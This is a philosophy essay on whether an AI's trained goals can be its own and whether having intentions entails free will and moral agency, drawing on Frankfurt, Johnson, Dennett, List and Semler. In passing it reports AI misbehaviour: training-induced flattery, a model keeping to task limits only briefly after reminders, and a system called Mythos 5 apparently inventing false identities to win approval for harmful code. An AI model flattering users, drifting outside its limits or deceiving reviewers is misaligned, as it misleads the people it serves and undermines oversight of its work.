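On Frankfurt's view, a goal that designers chose can be a machine's own if the machine is a reflective agent and endorses the goal. But designers might produce the endorsement too. Developers who train a chatbot to be helpful can also train it to say that it has thought about this and is glad to be helpful. Beth also endorses her new way of life, and Pereboom stipulates that Plum endorses his selfish desires in all four cases.

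It seems more important that the agent could reject the goal on reflection. The program might learn, for example, that full shelves meant throwing away tonnes of food, and then want something else. If it would approve of full shelves whatever it learned, it would be repeating its design, however sincere it was. This test doesn't require it to have chosen its own starting point, which no person has done either.

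Beth may pass this test, since she would reconsider her priorities whenever Ann would. Perhaps we should say that the dean did Beth a terrible wrong by destroying her old values, but that her new ones can become her own. If so, her case is a weaker reason to deny that a machine can own its goals, because nobody destroyed anything to give the machine its goals.

People who disagree about whether a machine's designed goals can be its own can still agree that some designs are wrong. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if AI systems had moral status, designing them to be willing servants would violate their autonomy. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude*, defends building intelligent robots that want to serve human ends. Parents who raise a daughter to want only to run the family shop may wrong her even if she reflects on it at forty and decides she does want to run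 it. So Bales could be right about the designers even if the servants' desires were their own.

### Goals that nobody wrote in

A language model gets its goals through training, not from developers writing them in by hand. Training a model to give highly rated answers can produce tendencies that nobody asked for, such as flattering people. The aversion to tedious work that Wang and colleagues found may be another example.

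Hakli and Mäkelä deny that learning makes a difference. They argue that a robot can't learn from rewards unless something counts as a reward, because otherwise it would have no motivation to do anything. They treat the robot's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, as a desire that its designers gave it and that it can't get rid of. This may be right about a robot that keeps learning and tries to earn as much reward as it can. But developers use rewards to train a language model, and the finished model can run without them. If it wants anything, it wants whatever training led it to want, which may not be reward. Similarly, evolution favoured people who left many descendants, but few people want as many descendants as possible.

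A goal the designers didn't intend clearly isn't theirs, but that doesn't make it the machine's own in the sense of self-government. A man who has been terrified of dogs since one bit him as a child may wish he could get rid of the fear, even though nobody planned it. *How to Count AIs* (2026) uses words like "want" in a purely behaviourist sense, in which an agent has a goal if it behaves in complex ways that tend to bring the goal about. In that sense, flattery can be a chatbot's own goal, but so can anything else it reliably promotes, including a goal it would reject if it could reflect.

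Training may matter more because it can give a machine many standards at once. The original warehouse program has a target but no standard for judging that target. A language model has learned from a great deal of writing about waste, fairness and honesty, and can criticize its own instructions quite well. These criticisms are weak evidence that it has any such standards, though. We would also want to see whether a criticism it accepts keeps affecting its behavior in other tasks without anyone repeating it.

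Suppose a model agreed that it should stay within the limits of its task, but kept to them for only a few steps after each reminder. It would be responding to the reminders, and it wouldn't have made those limits its own.

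## Whether having intentions entails free will and moral agency

Suppose the warehouse firm's new program really wants full shelves, and that this goal is its own by whatever test one prefers. It finds cheaper bread and cancels a small bakery's orders without notice, though it has worked out that the bakery will probably close. The bakery closes. The program cancelled the orders intentionally, but did it act freely, and is it to blame? Some philosophers think that only a free being can really intend anything, so a program with real intentions would already have free will. Others think a being can have intentions without being free or responsible.

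### Johnson's missing condition

Deborah Johnson, in *Computer systems* (2006), ties intention to freedom very closely. She argues that computers can't be moral agents, and she measures them against what she takes to be the traditional account of moral agency. It has five conditions:

1. The agent has an internal state made up of beliefs, desires and other mental states, one of which is an intending to act.
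2. The agent does something outwardly, such as moving its body.
3. The internal state causes the outward behaviour and directs it at some state of the world.
4. The behaviour has an effect outside the agent.
5. The effect is on someone or something that can benefit or suffer from it.

Johnson thinks computers meet the last four conditions without much difficulty. When the warehouse program drops the bakery, changes inside the computer cause it to send a message, the message ends the contract, and the baker suffers. Johnson's own examples include a signal that turns off a life-support machine.

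Johnson says that computers fail the first condition because they have no mental states. She adds that even if we could count their internal states as mental, none would be an intending to act, because an intending comes from the agent's freedom.

To show what an intending adds, Johnson describes two men, John and Jack, who have identical beliefs and desires about a woman called Mary. Both believe she is about to do something terrible, want to stop her, and see a gun within reach. John picks it up and shoots, but Jack doesn't. Their beliefs and desires can't explain the difference. Johnson says that John formed an intending to act and Jack didn't, and that this has to do with their freedom. She admits that this makes human action somewhat mysterious, but she thinks morality would make no sense otherwise.

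Like the case of the person who keeps putting off the dentist, the example gives a good reason to distinguish intending from believing and wanting, but it doesn't show where intendings come from. Jack may be slower to make up his mind, or a passing car may have distracted him. If the two men really are alike in every respect, nothing about them explains why only John fired, and it's hard to see how that gives John any more control than a coin toss would. Two copies of the warehouse program could also hold the same records and targets while only one had settled on a plan, and nobody would infer that the one with the plan was free.

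Defenders of computers sometimes reply that not all computers are deterministic, meaning that their present state doesn't always determine what they do next. Johnson answers that we have no way of knowing whether this is like human freedom in the way that matters morally. This fairly answers anyone who thinks a little randomness would make a machine free. But it also means we can't rule out that a computer's indeterminism is like ours, and Johnson still concludes that computers "are not and can never be" independent moral agents.

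Johnson doesn't think computers are morally neutral, though. She says they have intentionality, meaning that their designers have set them up to respond to certain inputs with certain outputs, and that users use this for their own purposes. This intentionality is derived, so it's compatible with her claim that computers don't intend anything. Her simplest example is a landmine that kills a child many years after soldiers buried it. Nobody was controlling the mine or meant to kill that child, but the mine, unlike a falling rock, was there and ready to explode because of what people had intended. She says the same about a program that plants harmful software in other people's computers and learns which methods work best. Its designer and user may no longer know exactly how it works, but she thinks this only means that they took a risk.

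Johnson concludes that the designer, the machine and the user act together. This is a good reason not to excuse the firm and the program's designers for what happened to the bakery, but it doesn't rule out that the program is an agent too. When a hired killer carries out a client's plan, we blame both of them.

### Dogs, toddlers and chess champions

If real intentions always came with the kind of freedom that makes people responsible, we could blame anything that acted on purpose. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), repeats a story from Peter Ashley, who let his dog sleep in only one chair. One evening Ashley was sitting in it, and he stayed put when she whimpered. She then scratched at the front door. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and took the chair.

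Dennett considers two explanations. The dog may have wanted Ashley to believe that she needed to go out, or she may just have learned that scratching makes him walk to the door. Either way, she scratched because she wanted the chair and believed that scratching would get it. Yet few people would think that she owes Ashley an apology, or that Donaldson's cat owes one to the mouse.

Someone could follow Davidson and deny that the dog has beliefs, because it has no language. But small children can often tell us their reasons. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, describes a toddler who shares his toys only so that others will play with him, and who would stop if refusing got him more playtime. He has a reason for sharing, but it isn't a moral reason, and Semler thinks he isn't yet a moral agent. Some philosophers say that certain animals are moral agents to a small degree, and one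 could say the same of toddlers and dogs. But children's responsibility keeps growing for years after they start doing things on purpose, so it must depend on something besides having intentions.

A toddler can intend to share or not to share and still be too young to blame, so having intentions doesn't entail being a moral agent. The example doesn't settle whether having intentions entails free will, because the toddler may be free to choose either.

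Dennett also thinks that being an intentional system is necessary but not sufficient for being a person in the moral sense, someone with rights and responsibilities. He discusses six conditions. The first three are that a thing is rational, that we ascribe beliefs and desires to it, and that others treat it in this way. Anything that meets these three is an intentional system. Even a potted ivy meets them slightly, since we can predict that it will grow round a corner by saying that it wants light. The other three are the abilities to treat others as having beliefs and desires, to communicate in language, and to be conscious of oneself in a special way. Dennett argues that each of these abilities depends on the one before.

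Dennett uses the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's explanation of why responsibility requires so much. People are responsible only for what they knew they were doing, because they can give us reasons only for that. And we can talk someone out of a plan only if they can give reasons and listen to ours, which neither the ivy nor Ashley's dog can do. Dennett doesn't think that even meeting all six conditions guarantees personhood, because he regards personhood as an ideal that human beings only approximate and thinks any pass mark would be arbitrary.

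Young, in *On Dennett's Conditions of Personhood*, objects that a being could be responsible without having any thoughts about what others think. Young imagines Grundy, a creature who takes humans for hostile machines and sets out to destroy them. Young thinks we would hold Grundy accountable, since someone has to answer for the crimes. But wanting someone to answer for a crime is different from finding someone guilty. Young also mentions that the law used to hold horses liable for throwing their riders, which suggests that we can hold almost anything liable. If Grundy couldn't grasp that his victims had minds, it would make sense to lock him up, but much less sense to blame him.

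In *Did HAL Commit Murder?*, first published in the 1990s, Dennett (2020) credits the IBM computer Deep Blue, not its designers, with beating the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in a game in 1996, just as Kasparov, not his teachers, deserved the credit for winning the match. But he says Deep Blue couldn't do anything blameworthy, because it couldn't even think of cheating. To be morally responsible, it would need beliefs about its own beliefs, desires about its own desires, and the ability to notice and criticise its own habits of play.

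Some current AI systems seem to come closer to moral agency. Dennett thought that the best evidence of beliefs about beliefs was a new trick for deceiving someone, and Mythos 5 apparently found one when it invented false identities to win approval for harmful code. This wouldn't make it responsible in Dennett's view, because he thinks responsibility takes more than beliefs about beliefs. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (Spiegel, 2024) suggests that we could regard AI systems as intentional agents with a moral status similar to that of infants and complex animals.

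### List's three conditions for free will

List separates free will from responsibility, which allows him to ask less of it. He thinks that anything has free will if it meets three conditions:

- **Intentional agency:** it acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires.
- **Alternative possibilities:** it has more than one course of action open to it.
- **Causal control:** its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does.

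He argues that these explain distinctions judges already draw, for example between someone who plans a crime and a sleepwalker who hurts someone.

List thinks that any intentional agent has alternative possibilities. When economists explain a car purchase by citing what the buyer wanted, they assume that the buyer had options, compared them and chose one. If there had been only one option, the buyer's preferences would not explain the purchase.

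Causal control requires that the agent wouldn't have acted without the intention, and would still have acted with it if the circumstances had been slightly different. List's intention to vote yes in a committee makes the difference to whether he raises his arm, but the exact state of his brain cells doesn't, because he would have raised it even if a few of them had fired differently.

If this is right, anything whose intentions really explain what it does has free will, or comes very close to having it. But List also says that people who act out of compulsion don't meet his conditions. Suppose a kleptomaniac compares two shops and steals from the one with fewer cameras. He has a goal and a choice of shops, and his intention explains what he does. List could say that not stealing was never one of his options. In that case he stole intentionally but not freely, so having an intention doesn't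 entail free will. If List says instead that the kleptomaniac was free, his account no longer explains why judges treat compulsion as an excuse.

### Deterministic code

An ordinary program's code and the exact state of the computer determine what the program will do next. This looks like a problem for List, because he thinks free will requires alternatives. Dennett sometimes denied that it does. His example was Martin Luther, who refused to renounce his criticism of the Church and reportedly said that he could do no other. Dennett thought Luther acted freely even if this was true. List thinks Luther could have given in, but only by abandoning his values, which he wasn't prepared to do.

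List's solution is that what is possible depends on the level at which we describe a system. Suppose the warehouse program chooses between equally cheap suppliers by checking the last digit of the computer's clock. If the digit is even it orders from A, and if it is odd it orders from B. Let *s*<sub>1</sub> be the complete state of the computer when the digit is 4, and let *s*<sub>2</sub> be the same except that the digit is 5. Then:

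*s*<sub>1</sub> → order from A

*s*<sub>2</sub> → order from B

Each complete state has only one possible outcome. But describing the program by its beliefs and goals leaves out the clock. Both states then count as one state, *M*, in which the program wants to fill a shelf and believes the two suppliers charge the same. *M* could lead to either order. So a system can be deterministic at the level of its code and still have alternatives at the level of its beliefs and goals. List thinks only the second level matters for free will, because there are no agents making choices at the level of code.

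Incompatibilists, who think we can't have free will if earlier events settle everything we do, won't accept this. The computer is always in one complete state or the other. If the digit is 4, the program will order from A, and we don't give it another option by leaving the clock out of our description. Similarly, if we describe a coin toss without the exact force of the throw, the coin could land either way on that description, but this doesn't make the coin free.

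List can easily deal with the coin, which has no goals and so isn't an intentional agent. He thinks the rest of the objection depends on looking for options at the wrong level. Our best explanations of what agents do often require that the agents could have done something else, and he thinks we have good reason to believe what our best explanations require. He would say the same about human beings, whose brains might be deterministic too.

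This is a good defence of the ordinary way we talk about people's options, but I don't think it fully answers the objection. In the example, the time on the clock determines which supplier gets the order, and the program has no control over the time. When a choice depends on something the agent's beliefs and goals don't settle, the result looks more like luck than freedom. List would need to explain why the possibility of ordering from B gives the program any control worth having.

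List notes that almost 60% of philosophers in a recent survey thought free will was compatible with determinism. Whether or not they are right, intention doesn't entail the kind of free will incompatibilists have in mind. If scientists proved that earlier events settle everything people do, incompatibilists would conclude that nobody has free will, but they would still think people intend to do things like go to the dentist.

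List doesn't try to settle whether any current AI system has free will. He denies it to thermostats and chess computers because we can explain what they do just as well without mentioning choices, and the original warehouse program would lack it for the same reason. He would be willing to ascribe it to a system so complex that we could explain it in practice only by its goals. As with agency, List treats our explanations only as evidence. If engineers later understood such a system well enough to explain it without mentioning choices, he can say they discovered that it never had free will, rather than that they took it away.

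### Companies and their strings

List thinks that corporations can have free will for similar reasons, and he draws on Kendy Hess's *The free will of corporations* (2014). Hess answers the objection that companies are puppets "dancing on strings controlled by external forces", which is very close to what Werhane says. Hess argues that companies act freely and are morally responsible because they act from their own "actional springs", or sources of action, and can respond to reasons. In *Do group agents have free will?* (2023), List calls this the most extensive defence of corporate free will he knows of, and he reaches a similar conclusion about free will by applying his three conditions.

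His point about levels also applies to companies. If we know how every director of the warehouse firm will vote, only one decision is possible, but if we know only the firm's policies and finances, several decisions may be possible.

Unlike brain cells, though, directors make choices. If the firm drops the bakery because one director changed her mind, her reasons may explain the decision better than anything about the firm does, in which case the firm lacks causal control. The firm has a better claim to control when it sticks to its old rule about suppliers that cheat their workers, even though all its directors would rather save the money. So a company may act freely on some occasions and not on others. Werhane, who thinks that human beings have a moral agency nobody can take away, could accept this and still say that a company is much less free than we are.

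Hess's conclusion about responsibility needs more support than List's conditions provide. List thinks free will is necessary for responsibility but not sufficient. He thinks great apes probably have free will but largely lack the capacity to think about right and wrong.

### What blame needs besides freedom

Semler gives a more detailed account of what else responsibility requires, distinguishing being able to act wrongly from being open to blame. To act wrongly, an agent needs mental states and moral concepts. A lion that kills a gazelle does nothing wrong, because it has no concept of wrongness. To be open to blame, an agent must also respond to moral reasons and have some understanding of why they matter.

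Older children can be in between. Semler thinks that if a girl called Suzie punches a classmate, she has done something wrong even if she isn't morally responsible for it. We would say so even when she wasn't there to learn from it, which suggests that we don't call it wrong only to teach her how to behave.

It is less clear that responsibility requires moral understanding. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn protects Jim, who has escaped from slavery, although Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly thinks Huck is responding to good moral reasons without recognising them as such. Semler agrees but denies that Huck is morally responsible, because he doesn't understand why he is right. Many readers will think he deserves some praise anyway. If he does, someone can be responsible for an action without understanding what makes it right, though Huck still has to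 be moved by good moral reasons.

Semler argues that none of this requires consciousness, partly because many beliefs involve no particular feeling. People who have never lost anyone can have the concept of grief, and people who have never been refugees can understand why being a refugee matters morally. We find out whether students understand a subject by asking them questions, and a feeling of understanding is often misleading.

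However, the people in these examples are all conscious of other things. Semler infers that because some beliefs, desires and intentions involve no consciousness, there could be a being that had only mental states of this kind. That doesn't follow, just as the fact that some banknotes are forgeries doesn't mean that they all could be. Searle would say that unconscious beliefs exist only in beings that can have conscious ones. If he is right, moral agency requires consciousness because belief does. Otherwise, Semler's examples make a fairly strong case that moral agency doesn't require consciousness.

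Semler also argued in 2025 that existing AI systems lacked mental states and didn't act for moral reasons. In one experiment, GPT-4 did about as well as graduate students on a test of moral reasoning, but it may have learned from similar examples. Semler thinks ChatGPT refuses to write something racist because its training rewarded answers that people rated highly. If they had liked racist answers, it would have given those. Semler compares it to a man who keeps a sexist joke to himself only because the women in the room would stop talking to him.

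The comparison isn't quite fair, because the man is thinking about the women's reaction when he decides to keep quiet, whereas a trained model isn't necessarily seeking the rewards that shaped it. Semler accepts that children also learn partly from praise and scolding, but says they later learn to reflect on moral principles, and doubts systems trained in this way can. To find out, we would have to see whether a model sticks to a moral reason when people would rate a different answer more highly.

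Semler's account treats responding to reasons as the control that responsibility requires. Semler acknowledges that this won't satisfy incompatibilists, and the account doesn't settle whether moral agents need the kind of freedom incompatibilists want.

The claim that a moral agent must have intentions is much more secure than the claim that anything with intentions is a moral agent. As Semler points out, if causing harm were enough, a patch of ice that made someone slip would be a moral agent. To be open to blame in its own right, a thing must be able to act for reasons, and that takes something like beliefs, desires and intentions. Werhane's secondary moral agents aren't an exception, because they act only through people who have these. On the usual view, responsibility also requires free will, though philosophers disagree about what kind. So if the warehouse program has no real beliefs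 or desires, it isn't to blame for the baker's ruin. If it does have them, we still need to know whether it could have treated that ruin as a reason to keep buying the bread.
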